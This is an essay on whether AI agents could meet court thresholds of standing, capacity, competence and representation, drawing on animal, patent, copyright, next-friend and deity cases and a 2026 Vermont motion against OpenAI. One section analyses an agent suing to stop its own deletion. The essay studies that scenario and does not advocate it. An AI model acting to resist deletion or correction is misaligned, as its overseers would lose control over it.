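# Legal standing, capacity and competence as tests of agency for AI systems

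## What a court asks of a party before it hears a case

Standing, capacity and competence are conditions that a party must meet before a court will consider the substance of a dispute. Standing requires that whoever brings a claim has suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Capacity to sue is the legal power to take part in a lawsuit in one's own name, which children and some adults lack even though they hold rights. Competence is the mental ability that a procedure requires of a participant, such as understanding a trial or giving truthful testimony. All three apply only to a legal person, meaning any entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties, such as a human, a company or, in some countries, a river.

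Courts developed these conditions for humans and the organisations they run. The conditions do not neatly fit AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals by taking actions with little or no human direction at each step. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in early 2026. Soon afterwards, a viral post there described an agent suing its owner over unpaid overtime, according to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror*. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) dismissed an apparent lawsuit of this kind as a stunt because an agent has no personhood and is not a company. That objection is correct but incomplete, because a court would have at least six other questions to ask, and an agent would not fail them all for the same reason.

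### An unpaid agent files a claim

Suppose a small software company sets an AI agent to find bookkeeping work online. The agent agrees by email to reconcile a furniture importer's accounts for $9,000, and does the job well. The importer uses the accounts but refuses to pay. The agent then drafts and files a complaint in an American court in its own name. It claims the fee under the contract, and double the fee under a state statute (invented for this example) that protects freelancers against late payment.

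The judge has to know whether there is a plaintiff at all. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons anywhere; they are tools, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Chesterman adds that commerce does not need it either. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, software can make a binding deal without being a person, because the law treats its actions as its user's. So the importer owes the $9,000 to the software company.

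Rule 17 of the federal courts' procedural rules, reprinted in *Title IV. Parties (Rules 17-25)*, requires a case to proceed in the name of the "real party in interest", roughly whoever owns the right in question. A judge may not dismiss a case for being in the wrong name until, after an objection, the real owner has had a reasonable time to join or take over. If the software company takes over, the case continues as though the company had filed it. A judge might not allow this, on the ground that a filing by a non-person is not a lawsuit. The company would then have to file a new case, but the importer would still face the debt.

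Suppose the legislature passes one more statute, which lets AI agents own money and does nothing else. Whether the agent is now a legal person depends on what legal personhood is. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, describes an "Orthodox View" on which, in one common version, anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty is a legal person. Kurki rejects it in favour of a "Bundle Theory", on which personhood is a cluster of separable entitlements and burdens, among them owning property, not being anyone's property, and having standing in court. The statute makes the agent a person on the Orthodox View, but on the Bundle Theory it gives the agent only one of the many elements of personhood. This disagreement matters little to the judge, since the remaining questions are the same on both views. But if Kurki is right, personhood consists partly of the answers to those questions, so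 it isn't a separate test that a party must pass first.

A plaintiff has standing when it is personally aggrieved, whether or not it has legal authority to act (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 2022). The agent can now point to an injury when a fee goes unpaid, because the new statute lets it own the money it would lose. In *Can AI Sue in Federal Court?*, the federal lawyer Meltzer (2020) found nothing in Article III, the part of the US Constitution that defines the federal courts' power, to stop an AI system from meeting the standing requirement.

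Meltzer thought the obstacle was statutory standing, because Congress had passed no law allowing nonhumans like these to sue. Statutory standing is the further requirement that the statute a claimant relies on gives that kind of claimant a right to sue. In the invented case, the claim for double payment depends on whether the legislators who wrote "freelancer" meant to include software. If they did not, that claim fails, but the claim for the $9,000 itself survives because it is based on the contract.

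Capacity is easy to confuse with standing, but a dispute over a county elections board in New York shows the difference. John Graziano, one of the board's two commissioners, sued the county, complaining that a hiring freeze had hampered the whole board and that delays in approving new staff had left his own party short of people. In *Matter of Graziano v County of Albany*, Judge Graffeo (2004) held for the state's highest court that Graziano lacked capacity to bring the complaint about the board, because a statute required a majority of the commissioners for any board action and his colleague had not agreed. He did have capacity to bring the complaint about his party, because each commissioner had the job of protecting their own party's equal share of the staff. Graziano's capacity depended on his legal power to bring each complaint, since his abilities were the same for both.

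Graffeo also repeated an older principle that public bodies, because they are created by statute, have no inherent right to sue and can do so only if legislation expressly or implicitly allows it. A judge could easily reason the same way about the agent. Under Rule 17, an individual's capacity to sue depends on the law of their home state, and a company's depends on the law under which it was incorporated. For nearly everything else, presumably including software, it depends on the law of the state where the court sits. If that state's only relevant statute lets agents own money, the agent may well have a right to $9,000 but no power to sue for it.

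Children are in this position all the time. In California a minor may enforce rights in court just as an adult may, except that a guardian must conduct the case, under a provision set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*. Kurki generalises the point by separating passive from active legal personhood. An infant can own property, be party to a contract that someone makes in its name, and be party to a lawsuit over that contract. An adult can also decide to sign the contract and decide to sue. (The vocabulary is treacherous here. In countries with civil-law systems "legal capacity" traditionally means being able to hold rights, so that infants have it, while disability lawyers often use the same words for the power to run one's own affairs.)

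Unlike the infant, the agent can negotiate, keep accounts and draft a complaint, but outside the supposition about the new statute, it has none of the infant's entitlements. A guardian acts for someone who holds rights but cannot use them alone, so appointing one would not help an agent that has no rights.

Even if the judge finds that the agent has capacity, someone still has to present the case. An adult human may appear without a lawyer, as a self-represented litigant, but a company may not, and courts resist attempts to get round this rule. In *Zero Point Mgmt v. Chase Bank USA* (2025), a trustee who had taken over a company's claim argued that he was now the real party in interest, so nobody was appearing without authority. The federal court rejected the argument. If the legislature had modelled the agent's status on that of a company, the agent would have to hire a lawyer even if it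 could write every brief in the case.

Courts rarely consider the competence of an adult who sues for money unless someone questions it. Under California's civil procedure code, as reproduced by WomensLaw, people who lack legal capacity include anyone who cannot help their own lawyer prepare the case. The agent would probably do well on that measure, though a court might require more than useful output before concluding that the agent understands.

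The court's judgment must also bind somebody. If the importer counterclaims that errors in the accounts cost it $50,000, and wins, it will want to collect. Chesterman points out that making a machine liable is an empty formality if the machine owns nothing. If the importer had sued first, it would have needed to complete service of process, the formal delivery of court papers that brings a defendant under a court's power, but the software has no obvious address.

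### What happens to a party that fails

A lack of standing is more serious than a lack of capacity. If a party lacks standing, the court has no jurisdiction, so the case ends however strong the claim. In New York, a judge may not dismiss a case for lack of capacity unless the defendant raises the objection in its answer or in a motion before answering, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Capacity to Sue Does Not Go to the Jurisdiction of the Court*. So if an importer's lawyer overlooked the objection, the importer could have to litigate against the agent, provided the agent had standing.

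Texas judges should pause a case if the plaintiff lacks capacity and allow reasonable time to correct the problem, according to a state supreme court decision cited in *Intracare Hospital North v. Campbell Ex Rel. Brown* (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 2007). In *Intracare*, Campbell had sued a hospital on behalf of Brown, an incapacitated man. She had not been appointed his guardian when she amended her claim to appear as his next friend, a person who brings a case for someone unable to bring it. The trial court later signed an order recognising her as his guardian.

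Courts are stricter with organisations that appear without a lawyer. The *Order on Motions for Reconsideration* (2026) describes a federal case in which the judge gave several business plaintiffs until 14 August 2023 to have counsel appear for them or explain why not. The plaintiffs did not respond as directed, and on 30 August the judge dismissed the complaint "without prejudice", which leaves a party free to file again.

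| What the court asks | Of whom | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood: can this party hold rights or duties? | Every party | The party drops out. The real owner of the claim may get time to take over; otherwise the case ends. |
| Standing: did the defendant cause an injury that the court can remedy? | Whoever brings the claim | The case ends, because the court has no power to hear it. |
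| Statutory standing: does the statute let this kind of claimant sue? | A claimant who relies on a statute | That claim ends. Claims on other grounds go on. |
| Capacity: may this party take part in its own name? | Claimants and defendants | A representative steps in for a child or an incapacitated adult, and the case may pause meanwhile. A public body with no power to sue loses its claim. If nobody objects, the case may simply go on. |
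| Representation: may this speaker present the case? | Whoever addresses the court | The court allows time to find a lawyer or guardian, then dismisses the case, often leaving the party free to file again. |
| Competence: can this person understand and take part? | Criminal defendants, witnesses, and civil parties whose ability is in doubt | In a civil case a guardian ad litem, whom the court appoints to protect a party's interests in that one lawsuit, can take over. A criminal trial usually stops until the defendant recovers. A witness does not testify. |
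| Being bound: can the court reach this party, and can the winner collect? | Mainly defendants | Without service the case waits. Without assets the winner holds a judgment worth nothing. |

Not much in this table concerns agency. A threshold tests agency only if passing it depends on what the party can do. One way to check is to ask whether the court's answer would change if the party became twice as able overnight and nothing else changed. For standing, it would not. For capacity, a gifted ten-year-old who had read every contract case would still need a guardian. In *City of New York v. State*, New York's highest court said that capacity "sometimes depends purely upon a litigant's status", and gave infants and people whom a court has found incompetent as examples. Ability matters indirectly in both examples, since a finding of incompetence rests on evidence about a person's mind and age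 is a rough substitute for such evidence. California even lets minors of 12 or over appear alone to request certain orders, but that exception also depends on age.

Competence does depend on a party's abilities, and so does the Californian question of whether a party can help their lawyer. Being bound by a judgment depends on ability only in part, because obeying an injunction takes ability but paying damages takes money. An AI agent could therefore become much better at legal work and still meet hardly any more of the requirements in the table, while a legislature could pass a statute that lets a far simpler program meet most of them.

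### The procedural claim

If ability counts for so little at these thresholds, the long argument over whether machines think or feel may matter less in court than people expect. The procedural claim is a prediction that procedural thresholds will govern the legal treatment of AI agents more than intelligence or sentience (the capacity for felt experience, such as pain or pleasure) will. This is trivially true if it means only that every lawsuit has to pass these thresholds, whoever brings it. The claim is interesting only if the thresholds have an effect of their own, so that changing an agent's assets, representation or statutory powers changes its treatment, and changing its mental abilities mostly does not.

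The procedural claim would gain support if judges decided AI cases on standing or capacity without considering the nature of the system, if legislatures tied an agent's powers to registration, insurance or a named human representative, or if systems became far more capable with no change in how courts treated them. The claim would be weaker if a court or legislature granted or refused status because of its beliefs about a system's inner life, or if procedural rulings merely carried out a decision about personhood already made on moral or political grounds. Chesterman distinguishes instrumental reasons for legal personality, such as accountability and convenience, from inherent ones, which rest on moral worth. The more lawmakers rely on inherent reasons, the weaker the procedural claim becomes. A legislature might also exclude AI systems as a category, without testing anything they can do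 or feel.

Meltzer's article doesn't clearly support either side. Meltzer identifies a procedural barrier, the lack of a statute, but urges Congress to pass one for superintelligent AI, partly to improve humanity's chances of survival and partly because a sentient entity with at least human-level intelligence would deserve access to the courts. Courts could therefore decide every case under the existing rules on procedural grounds, even if Congress's beliefs about sentience determine whether those rules change.

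A real case from March 2026 has the same mixture. Seth Brunell, who is not a lawyer, asked the Vermont Superior Court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its software. He said the change would destroy four autonomous "entities" he had found there and for whom he acted as guardian. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), Judge Daniel Richardson listed the motion's assumptions: that the entities were autonomous and had free will, that they had rights which would override OpenAI's control of its own product, that they had the capacity to make Brunell their representative, and that he had a legal right to claim on their behalf. The judge declined to rule on any of these assumptions and wrote that, even if the court passed over them, Brunell could not bring claims that belonged to somebody else, and so lacked standing. Brunell's own loss appeared to be financial, which did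 not justify an emergency order.

The ruling fits the procedural claim, since the judge never had to decide what the entities were. But it is one trial judge's response to an emergency motion, filed without a lawyer and decided before OpenAI had replied. The judge also listed autonomy and free will among the "critical questions", so he evidently thought them relevant. He left open the possibility of a hearing on a preliminary injunction once Brunell had served the company.

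## Injury and the right to sue

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", and judges have derived the requirement of standing from those two words. The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must have an "injury in fact", meaning a concrete and personal invasion of a legally protected interest that has already happened or is about to happen. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, not to the independent action of somebody outside the case. A judgment for the plaintiff must also be likely to remedy the injury.

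Conservation groups brought *Lujan* to challenge a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects in foreign countries. To show an injury, they relied on two members who had travelled abroad. One of them, Amy Skilbred, had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to go back and see an elephant or a leopard, but she said she didn't know when, because a civil war was going on. Justice Scalia accepted that the law protects a person's interest in observing an animal species. The groups still lost, because a plaintiff must be "himself among the injured", and a hope of returning some day did not make any injury imminent. Scalia also explained that the burden of proof grows as a case proceeds. General allegations may be enough at the start, but the plaintiff later needs sworn statements of specific facts, and then evidence at trial.

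In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the requirement that an injury be concrete. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, used software to compare consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. A car dealer then refused to sell a Nissan to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, who sued on behalf of 8,185 people. During the period in question, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to outside businesses, but the alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in its own files. The Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to sue over the inaccuracy. It compared the other files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

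Congress had given all these consumers a right to sue, but that didn't help the 6,332. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may let people sue over real harms that the law used to ignore, but cannot "simply enact an injury into existence". Physical and financial harms readily count as concrete. Intangible harms can count too, if they closely resemble something for which American courts have traditionally allowed lawsuits, such as damage to reputation. (These limits apply to federal courts. State courts follow their own rules, which are sometimes looser.)

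### Animals as plaintiffs

A plaintiff who sues under a statute needs statutory standing as well as a real injury. Congress can grant or withhold this standing, so judges must read the statute to find out whom it covers. The clearest guidance on nonhuman plaintiffs comes from two cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

The only plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit's *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) was the "Cetacean Community", a self-appointed lawyer's name for all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The lawyer argued that the US Navy's low-frequency sonar damaged the animals' tissue and disrupted their feeding and mating, and asked the court to order environmental reviews before the Navy used the sonar in wartime. Judge William Fletcher saw no reason why Article III would prevent Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name. He pointed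 out that courts already heard suits in the names of corporations, trusts, ships, infants and people with severe mental incapacity.

Fletcher then looked for a statute that authorised such a suit, and found none. The most promising candidate was the Endangered Species Act, which lets "any person" sue and defines a person to include "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Act defines animals separately, as the things that persons may sue to protect, so Fletcher concluded that Congress had not meant to let them sue for themselves, although the definition of a person, read alone, might cover a whale. He also refused to treat the world's whales as an "association". Quoting an earlier decision, he wrote that if Congress had wanted to take the extraordinary step of letting animals sue, it should have said so "plainly".

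Part of this reasoning would not apply to an AI agent, since the Act does not list software among the things it protects. The requirement for plain wording probably would apply, because allowing software to sue would be at least as extraordinary. Meltzer identified the same obstacle for AI systems.

In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia called Naruto allegedly took several photographs of himself with a camera that the wildlife photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published the pictures in a book, and the campaign group PETA sued him in Naruto's name for copyright infringement. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the majority of the Ninth Circuit appeals court panel, held that Naruto had constitutional standing. The complaint described economic losses rather than bodily harm, but Bea saw no difference between them for the purpose of standing. Naruto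 could have suffered these losses only if he owned the pictures. The complaint alleged that he did, and at that early stage the judges had to assume that its factual allegations were true.

Naruto lost because the Copyright Act does not expressly authorise animals to sue. Bea added that the Act lets an author's widow, widower and children inherit certain rights, and that these words imply a human author. PETA objected that the Act does not expressly authorise corporations either, yet they regularly sue under it. Bea replied that the Supreme Court already treats corporations as persons, and that humans form and own them. Humans also make and own AI agents, so a lawyer could try to use this reply in an agent's favour. It would not help much, because if a human or a company owns the software, the owner is the obvious plaintiff.

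All three judges in *Naruto* thought that *Cetacean Community* was wrong about Article III. The Ninth Circuit majority said that no other decision had given animals constitutional standing, and that animals have no interests that a court can recognise unless Congress decides otherwise. But a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier one, so the majority followed the precedent and urged the court to reconsider it. Judge N. R. Smith would have dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because nobody could validly act as the monkey's next friend. He said the majority had no power to decide the copyright question. A Ninth Circuit judge then called for a vote on rehearing the case before a larger panel, but the proposal did not win a majority, so *Cetacean Community* remained binding in the western states.

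The precedent is narrower than the majority made it sound. Fletcher had written only that Article III "does not compel the conclusion" that courts lack the power to hear a suit in an animal's name when a statute authorises it. Bea complained about the double negative and argued that, if nothing in Article III excludes animals, they cannot lack standing merely because they are animals. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular animal has an injury, and Fletcher never examined the whales' injuries in detail. Applied to software, the same reasoning would mean that being nonhuman does not by itself defeat standing, though the agent would still have to show that it had been injured.

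Fletcher's comparison with ships is also weaker than it looks. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* name an object as a party so that a court can decide who may have the goods when their owner is absent or unknown. This does not give the object standing. They add that, wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classifies AI systems as objects too. The comparisons with infants and corporations are better, though an infant is human and a corporation has humans behind it.

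### Thaler's machines

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents and a copyright himself, naming an AI system as the inventor or author. When officials refused him, he sued in his own name rather than the machine's. His applications therefore raised the question of whether a human can own rights in something that a machine has made without human help, which was not the question in Naruto's case.

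Thaler lost the American patent case in 2022, when the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held that "individual" in the Patent Act's definition of an inventor means a human being. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023, holding that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person and that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to a patent on what it had produced. Neither court had to decide how inventive the system was.

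The copyright case concerned a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Thaler told the US Copyright Office that his "Creativity Machine" had made it autonomously, and listed himself only as the owner. The office refused to register it, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett worked out the meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to a widow or widower, and needs a signature to transfer. The Act also treats machines as tools that have owners.

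One provision on Millett's list concerns the mind, since it requires joint authors to intend to merge their contributions. Millett wrote, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything", but the ruling did not depend on this claim. She said that none of the listed provisions was a necessary condition of authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that copyright protected even though the law barred them from owning the copyright. In her reading, the current Act, taken as a whole, makes being human a necessary condition, so a machine that could prove it had intentions would still not be an author.

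The Copyright Office accepted Thaler's statement that his machine had made the work without any human creative contribution, and rejected the work for that reason. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the D.C. Circuit declined to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the office. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* notes that the patent and copyright rulings both leave open how much human involvement is enough.

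On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's copyright appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). It had already declined to review the patent decision. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says the latest refusal ends Thaler's effort, at least for now. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, so the refusal does not settle the law for everyone else.

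The Thaler cases support the procedural claim only in part. As the claim predicts, the judges decided disputes about AI without measuring its intelligence. But Thaler met the procedural requirements, including standing, and lost because the courts held that "individual" and "author" referred to humans. This looks more like an exclusion of nonhumans as a category, which no change in an agent's assets or representation would overcome.

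### Unpaid money, deletion and suffering

An AI agent that sued in its own name would need an injury of its own. Three candidates are loss of money, deletion and suffering, and each depends on something different.

**A claim for unpaid money requires property rights.** The importer caused the loss of the $9,000 fee, and a judgment could compensate for it, but the bookkeeping agent suffered that loss only if it can own money. Naruto's case had the same weakness, since his claim to lost income depended on owning a copyright that the law did not give him.

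Suppose again that a statute lets agents own money. The importer would probably fail if it argued that the legislature had enacted an injury into existence, because all ownership of money depends on property law, and courts do not ask whether a company feels the loss of a payment. A statute that awarded an agent $500 whenever somebody insulted it would be much more vulnerable in federal court. The agent would have a legal right to the money but might have suffered no harm beyond the breach of the statute.

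The importer could also quote *TransUnion*, in which the Court said that federal courts resolve only controversies with "real impact on real persons". A majority adopted that phrase in 2021, the year after Meltzer found nothing in Article III to exclude AI systems. But the phrase sums up a passage about avoiding hypothetical disputes, and the justices were not considering whether a plaintiff has to be human.

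**Deletion could injure an agent that owns nothing and feels nothing.** If the software company announced that it would erase the agent on Friday, the agent could object, provided the law protected its continued existence. Standing has never required the ability to feel. The plaintiffs Fletcher mentioned in *Cetacean Community* included Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state, and corporations can sue although they have no feelings.

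*Lujan* defines an injury as the invasion of a legally protected interest, but the law generally lets owners erase their own software. A judge who followed *TransUnion* and looked for a traditional equivalent could compare deletion to killing or to the destruction of goods. As long as the law classifies AI systems as objects, the destruction of goods is the closer match, and the injured party in such cases is the owner.

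A legislature could change this by forbidding the deletion of certain agents. Whether that would create a concrete injury depends on what can be harmed, which philosophers dispute. If only beings that can feel can be harmed, deleting an unfeeling program does not harm it, and Congress cannot change that by passing a law. If something can be harmed simply by ceasing to exist, as one might say of a company that a regulator wrongly dissolves, sentience is irrelevant. The comparison is imperfect, because dissolving a company also hurts its shareholders and staff. So a sceptical judge could read a sentience requirement into the word "concrete", although the doctrine does not mention sentience here.

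A deleted agent cannot benefit from a judgment, so it would have to sue beforehand for an order stopping the deletion. *TransUnion* allows suits of this kind when the risk of harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial. A notice scheduling the deletion for Friday would probably meet that standard, but a general policy of eventually retiring old models would seem too indefinite, like Skilbred's travel plans. If the company kept a backup or ran identical copies, the judge would also have to decide whether this agent was losing anything. The Vermont judge in Brunell's case against OpenAI did not reach these questions.

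**Suffering requires sentience.** The whales' lawyer could point to physical damage, so Fletcher did not need to ask what a whale feels. An agent without a body would have to claim the suffering itself as its injury. Someone would then have to prove at trial that the agent could feel, though not that it owned anything. The agent's reports of distress would be weak evidence, because a system trained on human writing could produce them whether or not it felt anything.

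This injury is the most awkward of the three for the procedural claim, because sentience would become a disputed fact in a ruling on standing. A judge might avoid the dispute by turning first to the statute, as the trial judge in *Naruto* did. He declined to discuss Article III further because the monkey's claim would fail under the Copyright Act anyway. On appeal, Judge Smith objected that a court without jurisdiction should not interpret the statute at all. Judges who start with the statute can dismiss an agent's claim without mentioning sentience, at least until Congress plainly authorises agents to sue.

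Congress could also protect AI systems without authorising them to sue, as it has done with endangered animals. The Endangered Species Act relies on humans and organisations to enforce it, and they need injuries of their own to sue. A law against mistreating AI systems could work the same way, with researchers or users as plaintiffs. Courts would then examine the humans' injuries and might never have to decide whether the AI system had been injured.

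### Harm without action

Standing is a poor measure of agency because it concerns what has happened, or is about to happen, to a party. In *TransUnion*, the Court imagined a factory that pollutes land in Maine. The landowner may sue the factory's owner, but a Hawaii resident whom the pollution has not harmed may not, even if Congress has authorised both suits. This holds even though the Hawaii resident might be far better at gathering evidence and arguing the case. Nancy Cruzan could be a plaintiff even though she could not act at all.

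A plaintiff's ability to act does occasionally matter as evidence of harm. If Skilbred had booked a flight to Sri Lanka, she could have argued more convincingly that the loss of its elephants would soon affect her. Similarly, an agent with paid work scheduled could show exactly what a shutdown would cost. But this would help the agent only if the fees belonged to it. Otherwise, the scheduled work would be evidence of the software company's loss.

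Agency could matter more when an AI agent causes an injury than when it suffers one. Under *Lujan*, a plaintiff may lack standing if the harm results from the independent action of a third party who is not before the court. Suppose an agent empties a customer's account by mistake, and the customer sues the company that runs it. The company might argue that the agent acted on its own. At present that argument should not defeat the customer's standing, because the law attributes the agent's actions to its owner. If a legislature made agents legal persons so that they could sue, the argument might also become more plausible, unless the legislature kept owners responsible for what their agents do.

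## Who may speak for a party in court

An injured party that cannot conduct its own case needs a representative, and courts restrict who that may be. In federal court, Rule 17(b) mostly leaves capacity to state law. One exception, which might be relevant to AI agents, lets a partnership or other unincorporated association that lacks capacity under state law sue in its common name to enforce a federal right. One could argue that a team of agents is an association, but the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the world's whales as one, and a single agent could not qualify.

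Rule 17(c) covers people who have rights but lack capacity. If a minor or an incompetent person already has a general guardian or a similar representative, that representative sues or defends for them. If not, a next friend or a guardian ad litem may sue. If they have nobody to protect them in a lawsuit, the judge must appoint a guardian ad litem or make another suitable order, so that a child does not lose a case for lack of an adult to act for them. But the rule applies only to minors and incompetent persons. Even if a legislature made AI agents legal persons, it would be odd to classify an agent as incompetent if it could draft its own complaint.

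Mary Bush told a federal court in Pennsylvania that a nursing home was holding her elderly mother, Genevieve, prisoner and had barred Mary from visiting. The state courts had already removed Mary as her mother's co-guardian, and someone else held the post. In *Mary Bush v. Kimberly Goodall* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that Mary could not act for her mother without a lawyer, because a representative can bind the person she speaks for or give up that person's rights. The court added that having an official guardian did not necessarily prevent Mary from suing on her mother's behalf. Under Rule 17(c), a court may let someone else sue if the guardian is unable or unwilling to act, or has interests that conflict with the ward's.

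### When a next friend may step in

The leading case on next friends is *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Ronald Simmons murdered 16 people in Arkansas, 14 of them members of his family. After his first death sentence, he said under oath that he wanted nobody to appeal for him. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, tried to do so anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the attempt by seven votes to two.

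Whitmore first claimed an injury of his own. Arkansas compared each death sentence with others, and he argued that leaving out Simmons's crimes would distort the comparison if he won a new trial and was sentenced to death again. The justices found this far too speculative. He also argued that he was Simmons's next friend. A next friend does not become a party to the case, because the person they act for remains the real party in interest. A would-be next friend must explain why that person cannot appear, for example because of "inaccessibility, mental incompetence, or other disability", and must be truly dedicated to the person's best interests. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit lists a further condition from *Whitmore*, a significant relationship with the person. The Arkansas courts had already turned away a Catholic priest who had not alleged that he had ever met Simmons.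 These conditions exist to keep out "intruders or uninvited meddlers".

Whitmore failed because nothing prevented Simmons from appealing. Simmons's lawyer and the trial judge had questioned him about his choice not to appeal, and his answers showed that he understood it. Justice Marshall, dissenting, argued that judges had made the next-friend rule and could change it. He objected that the Court was instead using it to let a state execute a man whose sentence no appeals court had reviewed.

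Under these conditions, the more capable an agent is, the harder it is for anyone else to speak for it. An agent that could weigh its options and give clear instructions would resemble Simmons more than Genevieve Bush, so its supporters would have to show that it had no way of reaching a court. That should be easy if the developer controls all the agent's connections, but the same isolation makes it hard to prove a relationship with the agent. Harman-Heath (2020) argues that *Whitmore* can have troubling results when the military holds a suspected enemy combatant without outside contact. A developer could isolate a model at least as thoroughly by closing public access to it and running it only on internal machines.

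### Ships, deities and a river

Under admiralty law, a creditor can name a ship itself as the defendant, for instance in a suit over a collision or unpaid repairs. A marshal seizes the ship, and anyone who claims to own it must come forward to defend it. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship to pay the creditor. In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, although the owners were innocent. The owners appeared in court to protect their property, and nobody argued for any interest of the ship's own. An AI agent in the same position would be a named party without anyone to represent it.

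Indian law treats Hindu deities as having interests of their own. A consecrated idol can own what worshippers give to it, and a human manager, called a shebait, looks after the property and normally conducts the deity's lawsuits. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disagreed over whether one of them could move the family idol to his own house when his turn came to lead its worship. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India, held that the idol's will about its location should be respected. It sent the case back so that a disinterested next friend could speak for the idol, since the managers were poorly placed to do so in a dispute among themselves.

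A next friend also brought the winning claim in India's best-known dispute over a religious site. Many Hindus regard a plot in Ayodhya as the birthplace of the god Ram, and a mosque stood there until a crowd demolished it in 1992. In 1989, Deoki Nandan Agarwala, a retired judge, had sued as next friend of two plaintiffs, the deity and the birthplace itself. A Hindu monastic order, the Nirmohi Akhara, replied that it was the shebait and that only a shebait could sue for the deity. In *M. Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das* (2019), the Supreme Court of India held that the order had not proved it was the shebait, so the next friend could proceed. The judges accepted the deity as a legal person but not the land, partly because treating the land as a person would have prevented anyone else from claiming to own it. They awarded the site for a temple under a new trust, and five acres elsewhere for a mosque.

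The judges treated the idol of Ram as the embodiment of its worshippers' religious purpose, and that purpose was enough to support ownership and a lawsuit. They did not have to decide whether Ram exists or has wishes. This is good evidence for the procedural claim, since it shows that a court can settle what a party owns and who represents it without asking about its mind.

New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, which resolved a long-running Māori claim, made the Whanganui River a legal person and settled in advance who would represent it. Two people hold an office called Te Pou Tupua and act in the river's name and interests. The Crown nominates one of them, and the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate the other. Nobody has to prove in each new lawsuit that they truly represent the river's interests, and the government, a likely defendant, cannot choose both representatives.

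### Stone's guardians for natural objects

The American law professor Christopher Stone proposed guardians for nature in his 1972 article *Should Trees Have Standing?* Stone thought it no objection that streams and forests cannot speak, since companies, states, infants and universities cannot speak either, and lawyers speak for them. Under his proposal, anyone who saw a natural object in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian for it, much as a relative does for someone who can no longer manage their own affairs. The guardian would sue in the object's name. The court would count damage to the object itself as well as to its human neighbours, and any money awarded would go towards repairing the object.

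Stone's answer shows that a party can have rights even if it cannot appear in court. A newborn, for example, can inherit a house. But the party must have a right for its guardian to enforce, so Stone argued for legal rights as well as guardians. The idol owned its endowment before anyone sued over it, and Parliament gave the Whanganui River rights and representatives in the same Act.

In practice, a party that cannot appear in court can still lose its rights. Mary Bush could not sue for her mother until she found a lawyer, and a wronged prisoner whom nobody can contact may get no hearing. The loss comes from the rules about representatives and from a lack of money or access.

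Some readers doubted that a guardian could know what a forest wants. Stone replied that a lawyer for pines suffering from smog could state their wishes with more confidence than directors can say that their company "wants" to pay a dividend. An AI system poses the opposite difficulty, because it talks fluently but its developer's training and its user's prompts shape what it says. A user who asks a chatbot enough leading questions may well receive a plea for rescue, so a guardian would need evidence about the system beyond its own statements.

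### Brunell's four entities

Seth Brunell's case against OpenAI in the Vermont Superior Court depended on such statements. He offered his chat logs as evidence of four "autonomous presences", which he called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember. On 4 March 2026 he filed three emergency motions to stop a software update that he believed would harm or destroy them. Judge Richardson denied all three at 6:09 that evening.

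Brunell wanted the court to issue an order before OpenAI had a chance to respond. Vermont allows this only if sworn, specific facts clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable harm in the meantime. Most of the harm Brunell described would have been to the entities. He said he would himself lose contact with them and lose income, but he gave no evidence of what that income was.

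The judge said Brunell had skipped several steps, including showing that the entities were autonomous and that they could make him their representative. Both assumptions are hard to reconcile with his description of himself as their guardian, because people who can choose a representative do not normally need a guardian. When someone does need a guardian, a court has to appoint one, and the judge found no legal relationship between Brunell and the entities.

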